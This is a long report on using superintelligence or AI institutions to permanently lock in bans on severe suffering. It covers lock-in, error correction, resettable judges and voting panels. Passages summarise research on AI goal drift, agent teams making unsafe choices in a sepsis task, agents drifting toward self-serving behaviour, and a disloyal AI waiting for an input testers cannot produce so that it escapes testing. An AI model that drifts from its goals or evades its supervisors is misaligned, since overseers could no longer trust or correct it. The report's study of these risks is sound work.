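# Using Superintelligence to Lock In Protections Against Astronomical Suffering

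## What is being proposed, and what objection does it answer?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Most of the debate about whether to build one concerns human extinction. A smaller body of work concerns futures in which civilization survives, spreads through space and contains enormous numbers of suffering minds. Researchers call the danger of such a future an s-risk, or risk of astronomical suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of an outcome that causes severe suffering far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

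Some people who take risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) seriously would permanently forgo superintelligence, because a future of astronomical suffering might be impossible to undo. Others think a superintelligence with the right goals could make protections against suffering equally hard to undo. In this report, a "protective superintelligence" means one charged with enforcing protections against severe suffering.

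### The objection

The case for forgoing superintelligence runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would make some futures irreversible.
2. Some of those irreversible futures contain astronomical suffering.
3. No gain from superintelligence makes up for the risk of ending up in one of them.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence, now or later.

Premise 1 is a familiar worry in the study of existential risk. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures," including futures where civilization survives intact but in a terrible form. Premise 2 rests largely on estimates, cited by Sotala and Gloor, that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed all the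 suffering in Earth's history.

Most of the argument lies in Premise 3. In *AAAI*, Beckers defends a similar claim about conscious AI. Anyone who thinks that an AI could be intelligent far beyond the human range, and that an AI could suffer at all, has no good ground for denying that it could also suffer far beyond the human range. Refusing to build such an AI would guarantee that this suffering never happens. Beckers finds no comparable guarantee for human suffering, since even a cure for cancer might keep a future genocidal dictator alive. Humanity can therefore avoid this one risk completely without going extinct, and anyone who wants to take it needs to justify doing so.

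Beckers rejects the obvious reasons. AIs might also enjoy extreme pleasure, but Beckers argues that causing suffering is more blameworthy than causing the same degree of pleasure is praiseworthy, and that the gap widens as the degree rises. Humanity might gain a great deal, but Beckers argues that an AI's suffering deserves the same weight as a human's, and that there could be vastly more of it than of any human pleasure that AI brings about in the foreseeable future.

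Suffering that an AI might prevent gets little attention in this accounting. In a footnote, Beckers accepts that the conclusion would no longer hold if someone found a way to develop conscious AI that was certain to avoid extreme suffering. The reply to the objection is, in effect, that such a method exists, or at least one good enough to act on.

The word "later" in the conclusion also matters, because the objection is to ever creating superintelligence, while many people oppose only building it soon. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against rushing, but they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

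### The reply

Someone who gives the reply can accept premises 1 and 2. The dispute is over what irreversibility makes possible:

1. Whatever would let a bad future persist would also let a protection persist.
2. A well-aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, could use that persistence to prevent suffering simulations (computations that contain suffering minds), to block rogue actors and perhaps to reduce suffering elsewhere in the cosmos.
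3. Without such a protector, some routes to astronomical suffering stay open.
4. So building superintelligence could lower the risk of astronomical suffering, and an objector who counts only the risk it adds has left out half of the comparison.

The usual case for advanced AI rests on benefits such as cured diseases or galaxies full of contented people, which will not persuade someone who believes that no amount of happiness could compensate for torture. This reply rests instead on preventing a larger amount of torture, which the same person has every reason to care about. Since less suffering is all the objector was asking for, the disagreement becomes partly factual.

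Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make this point in general terms, without applying it to suffering. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.) They agree that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but point out that some degree of stability may be necessary to keep bad values out permanently, and that many groups would want certain catastrophes never to happen even once. A safeguard against such a catastrophe can't lapse for a generation, because the catastrophe could happen in that time.

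### What "locked in" means

Finnveden and colleagues call an important feature of the long-term future locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterward. Human extinction is one example. Another would be many independent groups leaving to colonize space in different directions, if their departure made global coordination permanently infeasible.

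Ord defines lock-in differently, as key aspects of civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change," but it is hard to say for whom. Suppose a superintelligence enforces a ban on torture and will never lift it, because it doesn't want to. The ban is as reliable as anything in politics could be, yet the superintelligence could easily change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill regards such cases, where those in power could reshape society but won't, as among the central ones that "lock-in" should cover. He calls the definition by Finnveden and colleagues the best he knows of.

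This definition of lock-in blurs one distinction, as Finnveden and colleagues admit. A society that rashly fixes its current best guess counts as locked in, and so does one that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind but probably won't. Entrenchment, which is deliberately making a rule hard or impossible to repeal, is therefore only one way to produce lock-in. A protection against suffering might also last because the people who could repeal it don't want to.

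### Three kinds of suffering outcome

How much would the protection have to prevent? Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population at some time suffers so terribly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some time have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
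- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the mostly unhappy lives outnumber the mostly happy ones across everybody who will ever live.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala imagines one galaxy's worth of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies' worth of happy people. Extending this example to two eras, with new people in each, is enough to distinguish the three kinds. The numbers below are in galaxies' worth of people, and all the suffering is severe.

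| | Early era: suffering / happy | Late era: suffering / happy | All lives: suffering / happy | Kind of outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future A | 1 / 500 | 1 / 500 | 2 / 1,000 | Astronomical only |
| Future B | 300 / 200 | 100 / 900 | 400 / 1,100 | Astronomical and net |
| Future C | 300 / 200 | 600 / 400 | 900 / 600 | Astronomical, net and pan-generational net |

These definitions count lives and ignore how long they last. If miserable minds exist for an hour each and happy people live for a thousand years, the miserable can make up most of the lives ever lived while being a small minority at every moment. That could easily happen with digital minds, since an operator might start and delete them by the million.

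Future A is the hardest test for a protector because many people would call it a triumph, even though it is an s-risk come true. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives a more extreme example of an s-risk, an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion. (Its standard is slightly different. It judges whether suffering is "cosmically significant" by comparing it with the future suffering that people can expect and can influence, while Sotala and Gloor compare it with suffering in Earth's past.) A superintelligence that merely kept the future good on balance would therefore not protect against s-risks.

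### Cause or cure

Sotala and Gloor's is still the fullest published case for superintelligence as a protector, and it depends on the idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom, who introduced the term, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

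Sotala and Gloor begin with the harms that could arise in a world without a singleton, some of which come from competition. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Industrial farming now confines animals in whatever way maximizes production, and by 2012 people were slaughtering an estimated 68 billion animals a year for food. The suffering was a by-product of getting labor or meat cheaply, and hardly anybody involved wanted it for its own sake.

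Sotala and Gloor take their future example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, most minds are uploads, copies of human brains that run on computers and work without pause. If anxious or unhappy uploads turned out to be more productive, those who used them would outcompete everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor note that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. The process would not stop just because everyone regretted it. Similarly, nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but this doesn't happen because nobody has the incentive to carry it out.

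Other outcomes come from deliberate cruelty. Advanced technology might let people keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, heal slaves after each injury so the abuse could continue, or fill game worlds with sentient characters who exist to be hurt. A player today can kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in one game, so the victims in such a world could outnumber the rest of the civilization many times over. A few sadists with enough computing power could cause suffering on this scale.

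A singleton could deal with both competition and cruelty. To deal with competition, it needs to be able to change which traits competition rewards. Bostrom identifies the ability to solve global coordination problems as the one property that all singletons share, and suggests that a singleton could avoid dystopian evolution by deliberately changing which traits succeed in the population. To deal with cruelty, it needs to control all territory. Sotala and Gloor single out superintelligence because they think that other ways of creating a singleton, such as a world government or a worldwide convergence of values, are unlikely to become available soon. They conclude that an aligned superintelligence should try to establish a singleton and use it to prevent suffering outcomes.

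That last step is weaker than the rest. It assumes that astronomical suffering goes against most people's values, so an AI aligned with those values would prevent it. Yet the same people sustain factory farming. Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful view from Ben West, who holds that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will drop cruel practices once kinder ones are cheaper, as meat grown from cells might become. West concedes that efficiency could also lead to game worlds full of suffering characters. An AI that faithfully served present human values might also adopt humanity's indifference to nonhuman minds. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, even holds that solving alignment is apparently neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. The protection would have to be an explicit goal of the system, because its makers can't expect it to follow from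 obedience.

The "cause" in their title refers to the harm the same power could do. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could build worker programs that suffer, run simulations full of sentient minds, or carry out a subtly flawed version of human values across the universe. Normally, a failing state's neighbors can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad, and none of these correctives is available.

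There is also a question about the baseline, because Sotala and Gloor compare futures with and without a singleton rather than building superintelligence with forgoing it. The dystopias of competition and cruelty assume uploads, sentient game characters and often space colonization. A civilization that forgoes superintelligence might reach those technologies slowly or never, in which case superintelligence would be a remedy for dangers that mostly arrive with it. Sotala and Gloor don't quantify either comparison, and in the Future of Life Institute interview Sotala says that giving real probability estimates is impossible.

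### Who feels the objection most

The objection has the most force for people who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. In DiGiovanni's outline, some of these views weigh suffering more heavily than other things, so that only a much greater amount of good can justify causing it. Others give intense suffering lexical priority, meaning that preventing it comes before everything else, no matter how much of anything else is at stake. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. It need not rank suffering above all other concerns. Sotala and Gloor mention two starting points for such views, the conviction that nothing can counterbalance torture and the idea, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, that happiness just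 is the absence of suffering.

An inequality shows how these views bear on premise 3. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines a person's normative exchange rate as the amount of happiness that, by that person's values, can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If *e* is that rate and *r* is the ratio of happiness to suffering that the person expects the future to hold, then by that person's values, making it likelier that there will be a future at all is good only if *r* > *e*. The Center applies this test to efforts to prevent extinction, but it applies equally well to a decision to build superintelligence.

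Someone who treats happiness and suffering symmetrically has an *e* of 1. Some prominent effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have privately put *r* at a million to one, which the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks is far too high. With those values, premise 3 looks plainly false. On a lexical view, no finite *r* is large enough, so extra happiness doesn't affect the decision. The decision then depends on whether building superintelligence would lead to more intense suffering than forgoing it, which is the question the reply addresses. For everyone in between, the decision depends on the uncertain value of *r*, which a protective superintelligence that worked would raise by reducing suffering.

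Someone can take the objection seriously without accepting its conclusion. Magnus Vinding, who writes from a suffering-focused position, doubts that even a temporary halt would clearly help. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), he argues that futures under human control carry worst-case risks of their own. He quotes Brian Tomasik, another writer on s-risks, who puts only a 52 percent probability on human-controlled AGI leading to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AGI.

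People with quite different values also have reason to want to prevent s-risks. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept Future A or even Future B for the sake of more happiness, but according to Sotala and Gloor they would want to avoid a future like C under all circumstances. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would help the one miserable galaxy in Future A before adding to the 500 happy ones. Defenders of rights can object that a mind in agony with no way out has lost any meaningful autonomy.

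DiGiovanni argues that because moral views disagree about what is positively valuable but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad, a person unsure which view is right may find s-risk reduction the safest choice even without ranking it first. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly expects people with no shared vision of the ideal future to agree on keeping a safe distance from the worst ones. If they do, a narrow rule against extreme suffering could win consent that no complete plan for the future would. But moral uncertainty also gives people a reason to keep their options open while they go on thinking, as DiGiovanni acknowledges. That reason fits poorly with making any rule permanent.

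### What the reply needs

For the reply to succeed, the protection has to meet four conditions. It must last, because an atrocity that someone could commit a million years from now is still an s-risk. It must reach harms wherever they occur, including in a private data center or a settlement around another star. In Future A, missing one galaxy in 501 is enough for the protector to fail. It must not itself cause suffering, either through a mistake in its goals or by giving hostile parties something to threaten. And someone must be entitled to set it, even though it would bind everyone who will ever live and nobody can consult more than a small fraction of them.

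## How could a protection be kept in force for millions of years?

If a protection against suffering has the same small chance *r* of failing every year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*, or about e^(−*rT*). For a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years, *rT* must be about 0.01, which means a yearly failure rate of about 1 in 100 million. At a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000, a protection has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

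*AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted in October 2022, gives the most detailed argument that an institution could reach such a rate. They say much less about whether anyone would do it. Their examples of goals an institution could preserve include a ban on weapons of mass destruction and reverence for a particular religion. The same methods would also work for a ban on severe suffering.

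### Why earlier regimes fell

Every past regime that aimed at permanence has fallen or changed. Finnveden and colleagues think this history is weaker evidence against lasting protections than it looks, because the usual causes of collapse and change might not apply to an institution run by AI systems.

Other countries are one reason regimes fall. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Other countries can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A world government would face neither threat, since there would be no other countries.

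Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without aging, so that alone wouldn't achieve much. An AI system doesn't age, and an assassin would have to destroy every copy of it.

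New technology changes which values succeed. Farming favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These shifts would stop once nothing important was left to invent. They might stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weaker one overtake it.

Finally, many regimes fall because soldiers or police launch a coup or stand aside while others do. An institution whose army and administration consisted of loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on them. (Whether it could also defeat enemies who have no inside help is a separate question about defense.)

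These remedies rely heavily on AI systems staying loyal. If the systems' goals can drift, they might turn against the institution, just as the generals they replaced might have.

### Storing what a rule means

The text of a rule is easy to preserve, but its meaning is harder to preserve because the people who write it can't foresee every case. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a dilemma that a new technology has created, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to work it out.

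Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the ban's meaning in minds that later generations can consult. These could be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed edge cases at length with the ban's founders and had a huge amount of data about the founders. Someone with a new kind of simulation could then describe it to one of these minds and ask whether the ban covers it.

A stored mind is data, and computers can preserve data extremely well. The simplest method is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. If a bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a single unprotected bit has only a 0.4 percent chance of never flipping in a billion years. With three copies of each bit and a daily reset, a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would pick up about two million errors in that time. With five copies, it would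 have a 99.99 percent chance of picking up none.

Better error-correcting codes need less extra storage than plain repetition. A system can protect computation too, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an enormous computation remains practical.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor hitting the computer could cause many errors at once. The institution would keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the stored information. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-ins, accepts this conclusion but sees it mainly as a danger, since a bad regime could preserve itself in the same way. It adds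 that nobody has worked explicitly on these error-correction properties since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced them.

### Surviving natural disasters

Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at around 1 in 10,000 per century. That is 1 in a million per year, a hundred times too high for the standard above. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years is 37 percent, so a protection that depended on human civilization surviving in its present form would probably not last that long.

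An AI civilization should do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes become global catastrophes mainly by filling the sky with dust for years, which kills plants and then the animals that depend on them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared, and they don't catch biological diseases. Computer viruses could in principle evolve by accident, but that would require copying errors, and error correction would remove nearly all of those.

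Finnveden and colleagues infer a lifespan of at least millions of years. Complex life on Earth will die out in one or two billion years as the Sun changes, so anything meant to last longer would have to move to other solar systems.

### Restarting the judge

Value drift is a harder problem than storage or disasters, because an institution that enforces a rule has to keep learning about the world, and learning can change what a mind values. If an AI's goals sat in a separate file that the rest of the system never altered, preserving the file might be enough. In humans, though, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out that the same will be true of AGI, so they look for ways to keep an institution stable even if its members' values sometimes drift.

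The main idea is to give as little power as possible to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and as much as possible to systems that have hardly changed. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original judge, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. For an important decision, it starts many copies and presents the evidence and arguments to them in different orders. The copies can discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies.

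In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a constitution could work this way. He imagines a global hegemon, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that takes four steps:

1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, all military and police AIs might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal ones and consult the AGI in disputes.
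3. It stores the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems still have their original goals as they learn.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly what the US Constitution means.

Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty without a hegemon. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require tools for reading an AI's goals from its weights. Nobody has such tools yet, but MacAskill thinks they are possible in principle. A ban on suffering simulations could start as such a treaty, but it would bind only the countries that signed it.

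The institution could reach a failure rate of 1 in 100 million gradually. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity," in which a government that can secure its power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them cover a million years. With a 0.5 percent chance of failure in each period, the institution would have a 92 percent chance of surviving all 17. If the chance of failure also halved each period, the total risk would stay below 1 percent forever. MacAskill also warns that a world which begins by committing to a few minimal moral norms could end up locking in much more, which is a drawback for anyone who wants only a narrow ban.

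### Supervision

Constantly restarting every system isn't practical, because some jobs take years of experience. Finnveden and colleagues would have systems that know less supervise the ones doing those jobs. For example, an AI doing research might think about a new design for months, while copies that had spent far less time on it approved or rejected every idea. The supervisors might not know whether each step was right, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

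Supervisors could also test a system by simulating situations it might face, especially ones where it could do great harm. However, a disloyal AI could wait for an input that it would recognize but the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. To catch such an AI, the testers would need to look inside it, or to have a supervisor step in whenever something unprecedented happened.

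These methods work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they are testing. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes roughly human-level AI throughout, which makes alignment easier. The institution can also ban unaligned AIs, so its own AIs don't have to compete with them and it can use slow, expensive safety methods. A protective superintelligence would be harder to align because it would be well above human level. For stronger systems, the paper suggests making each one only slightly more capable than its testers and using many fast testers to check each decision, but it only expresses hope that this would work.

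If the argument is right, a protection may not need superintelligence to last, because AI at about the human level could preserve and interpret a ban for millions of years. The case for using superintelligence would then have to be that it could enforce the ban better.

### Majority votes and shared faults

The institution could also put the same question to several judges and follow the majority. Suppose each judge has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a given period, independently of the others, and the institution repairs any faulty judge before the next period. A panel of five fails if at least three judges go wrong in the same period. There are ten possible trios, and each has about a one in a million chance of going wrong together, so the panel fails about once in 100,000 periods. A panel of 11 fails about 4 times in 10 billion periods.

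Now suppose there is also a 1 in a million chance per period of a fault that all the judges share. With one-year periods, the results are as follows.

| Judges | Yearly failure rate, independent faults only | Chance of lasting a million years | The same chance with the shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none | practically none |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
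| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | 99.96% | 37% |
| 101 | less than 1 in 10⁷² | practically certain | 37% |

Adding a few judges helps enormously if their faults are independent, but going from 11 judges to 101 doesn't help at all if they share a fault. The institution also needs to repair its judges, because otherwise about half of them would be faulty after 69 periods.

Less extreme correlations also limit what a vote can achieve. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for *N* judges who are each right with probability *p*. If the average correlation between any two judges is *ρ*, the variance of the share who are right is

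*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

As the panel grows, the variance approaches zero if *ρ* is zero, but if *ρ* is 0.2, it never falls below the variance for five independent judges.

Today's AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice test, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that continues, more accurate judges would also be less independent.

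Copies of one original judge are about as closely related as judges can be. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, and recommend voting only to counter drift that is effectively random. An institution could add judges of quite different designs, but it would then have to make sure they all meant the same thing by the rule.

### What will "suffering" mean?

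Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, and the argument about stable goals somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20 percent as fairly robust. These are probabilities that such a society is feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that anyone will build one.

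Doubts about whether an AI's goals would stay stable matter more for a ban on suffering than for most rules. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent a correctly running program from learning something new and changing how it interprets a word such as "suffering". Researchers call the extreme case an ontological crisis, in which the concepts that define an AI's goal no longer fit its model of the world.

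A ban on nuclear weapons would probably survive most such changes, because a nuclear explosion will still be easy to recognize in a million years. A ban on severe suffering depends on knowing which physical systems can suffer, and there is no agreed theory of that today. Engineers 50,000 years from now might build minds that have nothing like a pain signal but have states that serve some of the same functions. Even if the original judge remembered everything its founders told it, it might still not know whether those minds suffer.

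The judge would have to learn about the new minds first, and *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that learning has corrupted a judge. None of them works very well here:

- The judge's new verdict plainly contradicts the original values. This would catch a judge that allowed obvious torture. It wouldn't catch one that had wrongly concluded that the new minds feel nothing.
- A less-informed copy hears a fair summary of the new verdict and is confident that it breaks the rule. That copy might also reject a true discovery, such as that minds which seem perfectly calm are in agony.
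- The verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments. This would show that the question was unsettled, without settling it.

Telling goal drift from sensible adaptation is hard even in present-day agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still lack a general criterion for goal drift.

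When its judges can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that isn't the best but is sure not to be catastrophic. For example, it could ban building a new kind of mind. That default is workable, though it would also prevent many happy lives. It wouldn't help if billions of such minds were already running and both changing them and leaving them alone might cause suffering.

The institution could also ban the kinds of inquiry that might change its judges' minds, even if that meant an end to progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues mention this as an extreme option and hope that few institutions would take it. For a protection against suffering, it would mean keeping whatever mistakes people now make about consciousness. The ban would also be hard to draw, because whether a new kind of computer program can suffer is a technical and a philosophical question at once. (Whether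 the protection should be permanent at all is a further question.)

### Experiments on drift

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents keep to the goals that people give them. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by putting them in charge of a simulated investment fund. For example, an agent might be told to minimize carbon emissions while receiving emails and news stories that pushed for higher profits. Drift scores ran from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible).

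When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions nearly eliminated the drift, but it returned when agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a means before going back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few that it already held. The most likely cause of the drift was that agents copied the pattern of their own earlier behavior, but Arike and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive.

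Newer models did better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown practically no drift on their own, continued the earlier agent's drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept consistently to the original goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

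This somewhat supports restarting a judge instead of letting each one take over from the last. It also suggests that the briefing is risky, because a fresh judge that reads a long record of bad decisions might learn to make more of them.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction to follow throughout. In one setup, the instruction was to favor speed over a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. It showed no such drift when the instruction favored security and the comments contained arguments for speed. Agents generally drifted toward values such as security and privacy, which Saebo and colleagues take to be strongly held, and resisted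 drifting away from them. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave up privacy under pressure.

So a protection might last longer if training built it into the judge's values than if it were only an instruction. But the comments worked by appealing to something the agent already cared about, so a judge that cared deeply about suffering might be most vulnerable to the argument that breaking the rule would prevent more of it.

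Agents that keep learning after release may be at greater risk. In experiments reported in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), such agents shifted toward self-serving behavior, either through their own exploration or by imitating others. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of AI agents can't at the same time evolve continuously, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as it was at the start. Keeping an original judge unchanged would at least give such a society something outside its own evolution to check against.

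Supervision also depends on how AI systems behave in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and setup. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which target to miss.

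Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore poorly predicted how its teams would behave.

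On the sepsis task, much of the problem was that nobody took responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. These three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. They explained less of the gap on the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

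Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This counts against simply adding more layers of review. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent with the authority to fix anything in the project. Finnveden and colleagues lean toward a similar arrangement for institutions with complex goals, in which a central source interprets the goal and supervisors check that everyone else follows it.

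None of these experiments comes close to testing the claim about millions of years. They cover dozens of steps or a single project, and most of the goals are instructions in a prompt, while a stored judge would get its goals from training. There are also far too few runs. Even if the 240 runs without a bad purchase were independent, they would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1.2 percent per run. To show by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a yearly failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, researchers would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure. A million copies running at once could supply that in 300 years, but only for the kinds of situation that had come up by then.

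### Could the safeguards cause suffering?

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequently resetting human minds, or testing them in some ways, would raise severe ethical problems. AI systems might also matter morally, in which case an institution that relied on these methods could itself be a moral catastrophe.

Their description of how to test an emulated human shows why. The testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the person, put some copies under great stress, give them drugs or alter their simulated brain chemistry, and keep some in artificial environments for years. These tests would reveal a great deal about the person's loyalties. But if the emulation can suffer, they could also cause the kind of suffering the protection is supposed to prevent, and an institution worried about disloyalty would run them repeatedly.

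The authors reply that AI minds may be very different from human ones, and that it may well be possible to design systems that these methods don't harm. A protective superintelligence would have to be sure it had done so before it tested its first judge. So it would need to know from the start which minds can suffer, when it would have had the least time to work that out.

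## Could a ban on simulated suffering be defined and enforced?

A law against torturing simulated people for fun would be fairly easy to write, but it would miss most of the suffering that researchers worry about, which would happen in minds created unknowingly or for a useful purpose.

### What the ban would have to cover

Scientific research is one likely source of simulated suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) imagines a civilization that simulates evolution on many kinds of planet to find out what sorts of aliens might exist. If the simulated animals were like those on Earth, most would die in pain soon after birth. He also expects AI systems to plan for war by simulating huge numbers of possible battles, perhaps in enough detail for the simulated soldiers to suffer.

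A ban on creating suffering digital minds (minds that run on computers) for entertainment would be harder to enforce than it sounds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that nobody should do this, but they would still let a contented digital actor play a character in agony, as human actors do. The exception is an actor who imagines the character so thoroughly that the character becomes a separate mind and suffers. An inspector couldn't rule that out by asking the actor, because the actor would still feel fine.

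A superintelligence's workers might also suffer. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may be the simplest way to do so. If it is, a superintelligence might build pain into its robots and programs. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones help a creature build up skills and relationships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore find fear much more useful than joy.

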